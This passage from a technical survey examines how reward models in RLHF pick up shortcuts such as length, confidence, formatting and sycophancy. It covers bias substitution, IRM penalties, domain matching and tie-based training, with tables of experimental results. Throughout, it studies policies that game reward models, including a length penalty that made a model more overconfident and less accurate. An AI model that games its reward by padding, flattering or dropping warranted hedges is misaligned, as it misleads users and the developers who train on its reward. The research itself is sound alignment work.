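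Paraphrasing can find problems that no feature list includes, but it doesn't identify the feature responsible. The developer has to compare the wordings that changed the preference and look for something they share.

### From audit data to a policy's own responses

The checks so far use a fixed set of responses, known as *audit data*. A policy in training writes new responses, and it writes more of whatever the reward model scores highly. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that this difference matters most after a developer has tried to correct a shortcut. Removing the reward for length, for example, could make the policy rely on another shortcut that goes with short answers. The paper calls this *bias substitution*.

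The paper studies policies that have fully optimised the score minus the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The probability of each response is then proportional to

starting probability × e^(score/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. The result depends on the starting policy as well as the scores. If a policy's short answers also tend to be its most confident ones, making it write shorter answers will make it more confident too.

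The paper proves that audit data alone can't show whether a correction has worked. The example below is adapted from the proof. A reward model's score is the sum of a response's length, confidence and accuracy, each in standard deviations, and only accuracy is part of the intended value. In the audit data, the three features are unrelated. The developer removes length from the score, leaving confidence plus accuracy, and applies the same corrected reward to four starting policies with β = 1:

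| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success, with a side effect |
| −0.5 | 0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The changes compare a policy optimised against the corrected reward with one optimised against the original. Average length falls by 1 in every row, so the correction seems to work equally well each time. The audit data, the reward models and the correction are also identical across rows, so any score the developer calculates from them is the same for all four policies. Knowing the true quality of every response in the audit data wouldn't help, because the relevant correlations are in the starting policies.

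In the proof, length and confidence are positively correlated, so confidence falls when length does. The paper still counts this as substitution because its definition includes changes in another shortcut in either direction. Developers would presumably worry more about a rise.

#### What the proof assumes

The proof shows that four such cases exist, but it doesn't show how often developers meet them. It uses features with a bell-shaped distribution, cut off at extreme values, to simplify the calculation. The essential assumption is that the audit data come from a source other than the starting policy, as is normal for public benchmarks.

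If the audit responses do come from the starting policy, and the developer knows β, they can estimate the outcome without training. They weight each response by e^(score/β) to imitate the optimised policy, then calculate the average accuracy and confidence. But with β = 0.1, a response that scores 0.5 higher than another gets about 148 times the weight. A few high-scoring responses then determine the estimate, and the responses that the optimised policy would favour may be missing from the audit.

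Even the scale of the scores can matter. Doubling every score doesn't change the rankings or the ranking accuracy, but it has the same effect on training as halving β, so the factor of 148 becomes about 22,000. A correction that also stretches or compresses the scores can therefore change the policy in a way that a ranking benchmark can't detect.

#### When the outcomes can be separated

The paper also proves that the developer can tell these outcomes apart by comparing a policy optimised against the original reward with one optimised against the corrected reward. The developer needs to measure the true quality of both policies' responses and every shortcut in them besides the one being corrected.

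This result follows almost immediately from the definitions, since those two measurements define the outcomes. In practice, the measurements are hard to get. Measuring true quality requires an answer key or some other outside standard, and developers can only measure the shortcuts on their list. The paper acknowledges that a clean result rules out substitution only among the measured features.

### What published corrections leave unmeasured

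*Reward Bias Substitution* surveyed 30 works on correcting biases in preference learning, and found that none reported enough evidence to establish success by this standard:

| Evidence | Works |
|---|---|
| True quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| Quality improved in an optimised policy, but without measurements of a stated list of other shortcuts | 12 |
| No measurement of how the correction changed true quality in an optimised policy | 13 |

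The survey doesn't show that these corrections failed. The twelve in the middle row may all have worked, and a developer who cares only about quality might be satisfied with the evidence. For two of the five in the first row, the fall appeared only when the researchers retested the methods. One of those two, the method of Fein and colleagues, still improved quality for four of the five reward models tested. Their paper shares three authors with the survey.

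Another retest shows how a correction can pass an audit and still leave a bias. A method by Huang and colleagues estimates the relation between length and score, then subtracts it. On a set of general prompts, it reduced the average size of the correlation from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models. Those correlations were calculated across responses to different prompts, but best-of-N sampling chooses between responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four newer models ended up penalising length, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction.

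On maths questions the method had the opposite effect, and all five models favoured longer answers afterwards. With best-of-N sampling, accuracy on these questions fell by 3.6 points for one model. On general prompts, results got worse for two models and improved for two. This is one reason to estimate slopes from differences within pairs.

### A length penalty that led to overconfidence

*Reward Bias Substitution* also reports a training experiment. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, against one of the Skywork reward models that Fein and colleagues had tested. They subtracted a penalty for length:

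reward = score − λ × (number of tokens / 100).

A token is a word or part of a word. They trained four copies of the model at each of three penalty strengths, λ = 0, 4 and 8. The table compares training without the penalty to training with the strongest one:

| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence identifies correct answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
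| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

The third measure is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean confidence is uninformative. TriviaQA consists of factual questions that the model must answer in its own words. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so a developer who monitored only length and MMLU would have thought the penalty worked.

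Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their starting levels, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the changes. Confidence probably rose because hedges add words and reward models give them lower scores. Fein and colleagues' edits had already shown that this reward model gives higher scores to wrong answers without a hedge. Developers can therefore use edits to identify which features to watch during training.

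It is less clear why accuracy fell. A rise of 0.04 in stated confidence seems too small to explain a loss of 15 points, and the shorter answers may have left out useful reasoning. The penalty may also have been unnecessary, since several of the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested already penalised long answers. The researchers chose the penalty's strength in advance instead of estimating how much the reward model favoured length. The experiment shows that a length penalty can do this kind of damage, but not how often, because it used only one small language model and one reward model.

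Sycophancy was another plausible substitute. The researchers examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to people who had described a personal conflict on a Reddit forum and been judged at fault by other users. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after accounting for the model and the post, so a preference for short answers might encourage flattery. A correlation like this is only evidence of what optimisation might do, and training is needed to test it. In the training experiment, the penalty had no statistically significant effect on sycophancy.

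### The optimised policy as one more environment

An optimised policy is another environment, like a prompt pool or an annotator group, but it changes only the responses. The prompts, annotators and instructions can stay the same. The analyst can therefore collect comparisons between the policy's responses, estimate the human and model slopes, and run the invariance and residual tests as before.

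The policy can make rare features common enough to measure. A stock opening that differs in only 1% of audit pairs takes about 40,000 comparisons to measure well. If the policy has learned to use the opening in half its answers, half of randomly chosen pairs will differ in it, and about 800 comparisons give the same precision. The policy may also write answers longer than any in the audit data, which makes it possible to test whether the reward model keeps rewarding length after annotators stop preferring longer answers.

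Best-of-N sampling needs no training, but it can distort the slopes. A draft may win because it is accurate or because it is long, so longer winners tend to be less accurate, even if length and accuracy were unrelated across all the drafts. An analyst who hasn't measured accuracy would underestimate the human slope for length. Comparing the winners' average length and accuracy with those of ordinary drafts avoids this problem.

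If the same annotators judge the policy's responses, a bias they all share still can't be detected, because the proof about constant shortcuts holds for any number of environments. For example, they may approve of the extra length the policy has learned. The TriviaQA result was informative because its answer key didn't depend on the annotators or the reward model.

The main drawback is that this environment is specific to one reward model and one starting policy, so the developer has to optimise again and collect new measurements after every correction. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends using at least two starting policies from different model families and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. It also cites work by Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest policy.

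Checking with edited responses takes much less work than checking with optimised policies. Scoring a few hundred edited pairs requires no training and no new labels, so a developer can test every suspected feature after each correction and optimise policies only for corrections that pass.

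## Training reward models to be invariant

A developer who finds a shortcut can correct the finished reward model or train a new one with a method that discourages the shortcut. Some methods penalise a reward model for behaving differently in different environments. Others don't need multiple environments, but the developer has to specify the shortcut or rely on a network to separate it out.

### From the test to a penalty

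*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) turns an invariance test into a training objective. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all the data. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) aims to learn a representation of the data for which the same final classifier is best in every environment. An exact check would require refitting the classifier in each environment after every training step. The practical version, IRMv1, therefore reduces the classifier to a single number w that multiplies the model's output, and checks whether w = 1 is the best multiplier in every environment.

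For a reward model, let Δ be the score margin of the preferred response over the rejected one. Multiplying every score by w makes the Bradley-Terry loss in environment e

R_e(w) = E_e[−ln σ(wΔ)],

where E_e is the average over that environment's comparisons. The derivative of −ln σ(z) is −(1 − σ(z)), so the gradient at w = 1 is

−E_e[(1 − σ(Δ))Δ].

If this is zero, neither stretching nor shrinking the scores would lower the loss in that environment. IRMv1 adds the square of the gradient to the loss, with a weight λ:

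total loss = Σ_e { E_e[−ln σ(Δ)] + λ (E_e[(1 − σ(Δ))Δ])² }.

It helps to rewrite the gradient in terms of the annotators' choices. Take a pair in which the reward model gives response A a margin of m over B, and a share p of annotators pick A. When they pick A, Δ is m and the pair contributes (1 − σ(m))m. When they pick B, Δ is −m and it contributes −σ(m)m. The average contribution is

m(p − σ(m)),

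which is the margin times the error in the predicted share. The penalty is zero when these products average to zero in each environment.

In the constructed example with three prompt pools, the human slopes for length were 0.90, 0.40 and 0.10, and the reward model learned 0.47 in all of them. For pairs that differ only in length, by one standard deviation, the products are:

| Pool | Annotators picking the longer response | Model's prediction | Margin × error |
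|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 71% | 62% | 0.045 |
| Coding | 60% | 62% | −0.008 |
| Trivia | 52% | 62% | −0.042 |

The products nearly cancel when added, so ordinary training would leave the slope about where it is. IRMv1 squares them before adding, so they can't cancel. The squares are tiny, so the penalty needs a large λ to have much effect. With λ = 100, the total loss for these pairs is lowest at a length slope of about 0.03, so the model almost stops using length.

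### What satisfies the penalty

The penalty imposes one condition on the scale of the scores in each environment. A reward model can meet these conditions and still rely on shortcuts, because errors from different features can cancel within an environment.

Suppose annotators in an advice pool have a slope of 0.6 for length and 0.2 for bullets, while in a coding pool the slopes are 0.2 and 0.6. The two responses in every pair differ by one unit in both features. A reward model that gives each feature a slope of 0.4 makes these predictions:

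| Pair | Picking the longer response, advice | Picking the longer response, coding | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer response has more bullets | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| Longer response has fewer bullets | 60% | 40% | 50% |

The predictions are exactly right when the longer response has more bullets. When it has fewer, they are wrong in both pools, but the errors get no weight because the margin is zero. The penalty is therefore zero, even though both features would fail an invariance test. A third pool in which both slopes were 0.6 would expose the problem, since annotators there would pick a response that is longer and has more bullets 77% of the time.

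In general, each environment adds one equation that the feature weights must satisfy, so a few environments can't rule out many shortcuts. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) proves a similar result for linear models. Unless the environments outnumber the shortcut features, a model that uses those features can satisfy IRM's constraint with a lower loss than one that ignores them. Six prompt pools would be too few for a reward model that can detect dozens of style features.

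Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, identified a gap between IRMv1 and the full version of the method. They found simple problems, much like the ones that motivated IRM, on which IRMv1 generalises worse than ordinary training. The reward model version of the gap is easy to construct. Full invariance requires a given margin to mean the same thing in every environment, but a single multiplier can't check every margin separately. Here are two pools in which half the pairs have a margin of 0.5 and half a margin of 1:

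| Margin | Picking the higher-scored response, pool 1 | Picking the higher-scored response, pool 2 | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 72% | 52% | 62% |
| 1.0 | 68% | 78% | 73% |

In each pool, a 10-point error at the smaller margin offsets a 5-point error at the larger one, so the penalty is zero. But a margin of 0.5 predicts a clear preference in one pool and almost none in the other.

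A large reward model can also satisfy the penalty by memorising its training data. If it scores every preferred response 10 points above the rejected one, 1 − σ(Δ) is about 0.00005, and the gradient almost disappears in every environment, whatever features the model uses. This suggests calculating the penalty on comparisons the model hasn't fitted.

Annotator groups raise a different problem, because noise changes the scale of the slopes. In the earlier example of a careful and a hurried group, the hurried group's slopes for length and accuracy were both half as large. The best multiplier for the hurried group's choices is therefore half that for the careful group's, so no useful score can satisfy the condition for both groups. With a large λ, training would shrink the slopes for both accuracy and length. Giving each group its own multiplier wouldn't help, because IRMv1 checks only the multiplier.

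A reward model that copies a constant shortcut from its annotators has no errors for the penalty to detect.

### Environments built to expose a shortcut

IRM can still work well when someone designs the environments for it. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, planted shortcuts in three text-classification datasets and trained two classifiers on each, one with ordinary training and one with IRMv1. Each classifier was a single trainable layer on top of a fixed language model.

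In one set-up, they inserted a word associated with a label throughout each text. The word matched the correct label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but never in the test data. They also gave 20% of the texts a wrong label, to encourage the classifier to rely on the inserted word instead of the real content. When the classifier sorted book reviews into helpful and unhelpful, its test accuracy was 12% with ordinary training and 67% with IRMv1.

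Grunenwald and colleagues tried three ways of creating the shortcut on each dataset. IRMv1 did better in all nine reversed tests, by 7 to 58 percentage points. It did worse on data resembling the training set, by 2 to 12 points, because it had stopped using a feature that was still useful there.

They also varied how much the shortcut's strength differed between the two environments. Even a small difference often helped, and larger differences tended to help more. With no difference, the environments are identical and IRMv1 reduces to ordinary training. The shortcut is then constant, and a test with the shortcut reversed reveals it clearly.

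Results were mixed for more natural shortcuts. The researchers resampled a set of biographies so that a person's gender matched the stereotype for their profession 99% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other. When they reversed the association, average accuracy over ten pairs of professions was 43% with ordinary training and 79% with IRMv1.

They added the name Morgan Freeman to positive film reviews and Adam Sandler to negative ones, with some exceptions in one environment. The language model probably already had associations with these names. With λ = 100, accuracy on reviews with a misleading name rose from 57% to 67%, but accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 76% to 72%, so the developer has to decide how much of that accuracy to give up.

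These experiments had two environments and usually one dominant shortcut. Real prompt pools may not have such a favourable ratio of environments to shortcuts. Grunenwald and colleagues cite a study by Dranker and colleagues in which models judged whether one sentence follows from another. IRM helped little when the environments were natural genres of text, and more when the researchers built environments that differed in a known bias.

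A developer could do the same with preference data by sampling comparisons so that the longer response wins 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. But the developer would have to suspect length in advance, which removes much of IRM's appeal. This sampling also selects comparisons by their outcome. If correct answers tend to be long, dropping comparisons that the longer answer won also drops many that the correct answer won, so correctness alone no longer predicts choices equally well in both environments.

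### Letting an algorithm choose the groups

Often nobody knows which environments would expose a shortcut. *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* (Zheng, Shen and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to infer them for RLHF. It applied invariant learning to the policy and left the reward model unchanged.

Their method alternates between two steps. A classifier divides the policy's responses into two groups so that the average rewards of the groups differ as much as possible. The policy then trains to maximise

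average reward − β × variance of the group averages,

where β is the strength of the penalty. In practice, the groups separate easy prompts from hard ones. The method also relaxes the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy on the hard prompts, so that the policy can explore more there. Zheng and colleagues report more stable training and better generalisation than standard reinforcement learning for a general assistant and for summarisation.

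The method is meant to make reward invariant by equalising what each group receives, whereas an invariance test compares how features relate to preference. One kind of invariance can hold without the other. If padding adds 0.5 to the reward in both groups, it raises the average and leaves the variance unchanged, so the objective encourages padding. The paper's plots of reward in the two groups couldn't reveal this, because a padded response scores well on them.

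A Bradley-Terry reward model's scores aren't comparable across prompts, so a group can look easy just because its prompts get higher scores.

One could instead divide a reward model's training comparisons into the groups that make the penalty largest. The search for these groups would need limits, because the worst split can make a good feature look unstable. For example, one group might contain every comparison that the correct answer won, and the other every comparison that it lost. Correctness would then have a positive slope in the first group and a negative slope in the second, and the penalty would push the reward model to ignore correctness. Splitting by the prompt alone avoids this problem.

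### Making two domains look alike

In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury (2025) train a reward model using preference labels from one domain (the source) and only unlabelled text from another (the target). The reward model has two parts attached to the same language model. One learns from the source labels to score responses. The other, the critic, measures the distance between source and target texts in the language model's internal representation, and training changes the representation to reduce that distance.

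They justify this with a bound on the error in the target domain:

target error ≤ source error + (K/2) × distance between the domains,

where K limits how quickly the score can change from one text to a similar one. The bound assumes that the same rule determines preferences in both domains.

The source and target differed in language, writing quality, amount of data or difficulty:

| Source | Target | Labels from source only | With domain matching | With target labels |
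|---|---|---|---|---|
| English legal questions | The same forum in Korean | 60% | 68% | 69% |
| Legal questions in polished English | Original Reddit posts | 71% | 76% | 77% |
| Ten safety comparisons | The rest of the dataset | 82–86% | 85–97% | 100% |

The first two rows use posts from a Reddit forum, but machine translation and automatic rewriting created the difference between the domains. The paper also used forums about science and simple explanations, but did not treat one forum as the source and another as the target. None of the experiments compared annotator groups. On the harder task of moving from fragments of student arguments to whole essays, the rank correlation with human marks rose only from 0.51 to 0.56. A model trained on marked essays reached 0.86.

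Matching the domains can fail when they contain different proportions of good answers. If 70% of source answers are good but only 30% of target answers are, making the two sets look identical forces some bad target answers to resemble good source answers.

Accuracy on the Reddit posts couldn't reveal a constant shortcut, because Reddit users' votes supplied both the training and the test labels. A small experiment with food words tested shortcuts more clearly. The model had to pick the odd one out from lists of four items from one category and one from another. A model trained on lists with four fruits could learn to pick whatever isn't a fruit. On other categories, models trained the ordinary way often did no better than guessing, while those trained with domain matching usually learned the right rule. But picking the non-fruit failed in the target domain, so it wasn't a constant shortcut.

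Wu and Choudhury also describe how the method could fail on such a task. Each source list might contain fruit and one vegetable, while each target list contains vegetables and one fruit. The model could then learn similar representations for the two domains while still relying on "not fruit". They suggest using more varied target data.

In another experiment, the reward model adapted after each round of reinforcement learning, using the policy's latest responses as the target. The policy learned faster when to comply with questions that might be harmful and when to refuse them. Here the correct decision was known independently of the reward model, so the test could have exposed a constant shortcut that led to wrong decisions.

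### When annotators rely on different things

Differences between annotators can in principle separate shortcuts from the qualities that matter. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, prove this for annotators who each consider only some of the factors in a response.

Suppose Ana judges by accuracy, clarity and length, and Ben judges by accuracy, clarity and formatting. Their shared factors are accuracy and clarity. The theorem gives conditions under which a model can recover the information in the shared factors without anyone naming them. The model doesn't recover each factor separately, so it may mix accuracy and clarity together.

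The result requires several assumptions:

- Each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of the factors they use, plus independent noise.
- The responses vary in as many independent ways as there are factors, and so do the possible weights.
- The weights never cancel each other out exactly.
- Every annotator uses every non-spurious factor.
- No spurious factor matters to every annotator.

The last assumption rules out a constant shortcut. Ng and colleagues say that a spurious factor which everyone considers would be indistinguishable from a real one, which agrees with the proof about shared biases. A shared factor needn't have the same weight for everyone. If Ana likes long answers and Ben dislikes them, both use length, so length is a shared factor even though its slope fails an invariance test.

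Real annotators are unlikely to fit these conditions closely. Movva and colleagues modelled individual slopes for lists as normally distributed, so the probability that any annotator's slope is exactly zero is zero. Under that model, formatting would count as a shared factor. The requirement that everyone use every good quality is also strict. If a third annotator can't check facts, accuracy no longer counts as shared. Adding annotators can therefore remove real qualities as well as shortcuts.

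The theorem also assumes the analyst observes each annotator's reward as a number, but most preference datasets record only choices. Ng and colleagues didn't test this version on annotators, real or simulated. Their experiments cover a separate theorem, in which the developer names the shortcut and the method learns a representation independent of it.

### Naming the shortcut

If the developer can name and measure a shortcut, training can penalise it directly. This works for constant shortcuts too, because the developer supplies the judgement that the feature shouldn't matter.

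Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, sort responses into bins by the named feature, such as short, medium and long for length. They add a penalty to the training loss for differences in score distributions between bins. The *unconditional* version compares all responses across bins. The *conditional* version compares preferred responses only with other preferred responses, and rejected ones only with other rejected ones.

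They tested sycophancy by adding "Yes, you are right." to the preferred response 80% of the time and to the rejected response 20% of the time. They then trained policies against the resulting reward models and took 50 responses to each test question. The table shows how often all 50 contained the phrase:

| Reward model | Questions where every response had the phrase |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93% |
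| Unconditional penalty | 63% |
| Conditional penalty | 20% |

The conditional version should do better here because the researchers knew which answer was preferred before they added the phrase. The label came first, as with the star ratings that Veitch and colleagues discuss, so the scores should be independent of the phrase only when the label is held fixed.

This test could reveal a constant shortcut, since the phrase "Yes, you are right" had the same relation to preference throughout the training data. But it is a poor test of flattery, because the user in each question had suggested the correct answer, which made the phrase true.

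The other tests also covered named features. For length, a stronger penalty made the reward model rank shorter responses higher, and policies won more often than with a simple length penalty. In film reviews where positive sentiment always went with one topic, such as comedy, the conditional penalty reduced the bias but lowered accuracy, from 74% to 56% on reviews that mentioned music. No version was best on every dataset. Ng and colleagues compared their method with Wang and colleagues' on similar data with a planted phrase. As they varied how often the phrase went with the correct answer, their method's lowest accuracy was 63%, compared with 54% for Wang and colleagues' method and 47% for an ordinary reward model.

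#### Several shortcuts at once

In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) penalise several named features together. They call their method "group-invariant", where "group" means a mathematical set of transformations, such as lengthening a response or changing its tone. The method does not use prompt pools or annotator groups as environments.

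It changes the usual loss in two ways. One change subtracts a similarity term from the score margin:

−ln σ(margin − λ₁ × similarity).

Similarity is close to 1 when the two responses have nearly the same length, tone and other named features, and close to 0 when they differ greatly. The loss is therefore higher for well-matched pairs, so they influence training more. The effect is probably small, since λ₁ never exceeds 0.1. For a margin of 1.0, the largest adjustment raises the loss from 0.31 to 0.34.

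The other change adds the squared correlation between the score and each named feature, calculated over a batch of responses to different prompts. A reward model could therefore reduce the correlation by lowering all its scores on prompts that get long answers, and still prefer the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

With an 8-billion-parameter model, the method scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 84.7% for an ordinary reward model of the same size. On RM-Bench, which includes misleading differences in style, it averaged 71.0%, just above the best alternative at 70.1%. It scored only 46.9% on that benchmark's hard comparisons, below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that it still relies somewhat on style. Benchmarks like these can reveal a constant shortcut if their labels come from an outside standard.

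Ye and colleagues also report that the score's correlations with length, tone and sycophancy fell to nearly zero on RM-Bench. This is weaker evidence, because training targeted the same kind of correlation. The features the paper lists for the penalty include sycophancy, creativity and helpfulness, all rated by GPT-4o. Discouraging a correlation with helpfulness would seem to defeat the purpose of the reward model.

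#### Teaching the model that two responses tie

Another way to specify a shortcut is to train the model on pairs of responses that differ only in that feature. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) change the spurious features of a preferred response while keeping its quality the same. They then add the original and edited responses to the training data as a pair, with each winning equally often. They use direct preference optimisation, but its loss has the same form as a reward model's.

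If the model gives one of the tied responses a margin of m, the average loss is

−½[ln σ(m) + ln σ(−m)],

which is lowest when m is zero. The strength of the push towards zero is proportional to tanh(m/2). A tie with a margin of 2 therefore pushes about three times as hard as one with a margin of 0.5, and a tie that already has equal scores does nothing.

This suggests choosing the ties on which the model has the largest margins. Moya and colleagues prove that, for a simple linear model and small amounts of tie training, this is the best rule on average among those that use only the margins. The proof assumes that the edits vary the spurious features in the same pattern as the original data. In their experiments, which include language models, ties selected this way reduced reliance on shortcuts about as much as a larger number of random ties.

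Adding more ordinary comparisons wouldn't have the same effect, because the shortcut would predict preference just as well in the new data. RRM also uses ties, but its ties pair responses borrowed from other prompts, while these compare two on-topic answers. Moya and colleagues use ties held out from training to measure the remaining reliance on the shortcut, so they can detect a constant shortcut as long as the edit changes it. The edit must also leave quality unchanged, which is as hard to guarantee here as in an audit.

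All these methods leave unnamed shortcuts free to grow, so a developer still has to check for bias substitution in the policy's responses.

### Learning which factors to ignore

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* tries to avoid naming anything. It divides the language model's internal representation of a response into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part. Only the causal part feeds into the score. The training combines four aims:

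- The causal part must predict the annotators' choices.
- It should contain as little other information as possible.
- An extra network tries to predict the choices from the non-causal part, and training changes that part to make the prediction fail.
- The two parts together must be enough to reconstruct the original representation.

These aims separate information that predicts preference from information that doesn't, so they give no obvious reason to discard a shortcut that predicts preference well. If annotators favour long answers everywhere, length helps predict their choices and belongs in the "causal" part by this standard.

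The paper's sycophancy test is therefore surprising. The researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. If the additions were independent, only the preferred response had the phrase in 64% of pairs, and only the rejected one in 4%. Those odds of 16 to 1 make the phrase an excellent predictor. In the test data, the researchers added it to 30% of both kinds of response, so that it carried no information:

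| Reward model | Accuracy, trained and tested on original data | Accuracy, trained and tested with the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.6% | 59.2% |
| Factored | 72.3% | 70.6% |

The ordinary model scored about what it would if the phrase decided every pair in which only one response contained it. These pairs make up 42% of the test, and the model would get half of them right. With its usual accuracy on the rest, it would score about 62%. The factored model lost only 1.7 points, so it evidently relied on the phrase much less.

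This is good evidence about a constant shortcut, since the phrase had the same relation to preference throughout training. But the training objective doesn't explain the result. The limit on how much information the causal part can hold may have favoured content over the phrase. If so, other shortcuts might behave differently. A stock opening is also far simpler than flattery, which depends on what the user believes.

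The length test is less informative. The researchers sorted preferred solutions to maths problems by length and compared the average score in each range. The factored model's averages had a standard deviation of only 0.03, while the other reward models scored long solutions lower. But the solutions were to different problems, so length varied along with difficulty, and scores for different prompts aren't directly comparable. Lengthening a correct solution without changing its content would have isolated the effect of length.

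The strongest evidence that the method is useful comes from policies trained on maths problems, because their answers can be checked against a key. On the five benchmarks that differed from the training data, policies averaged 89.6% with the factored reward model and 83.1% with an ordinary one. But GoalRM, a contrastive training method that does not separate causal from non-causal factors, reached 88.5%, so most of the gain over ordinary training may not depend on that separation.
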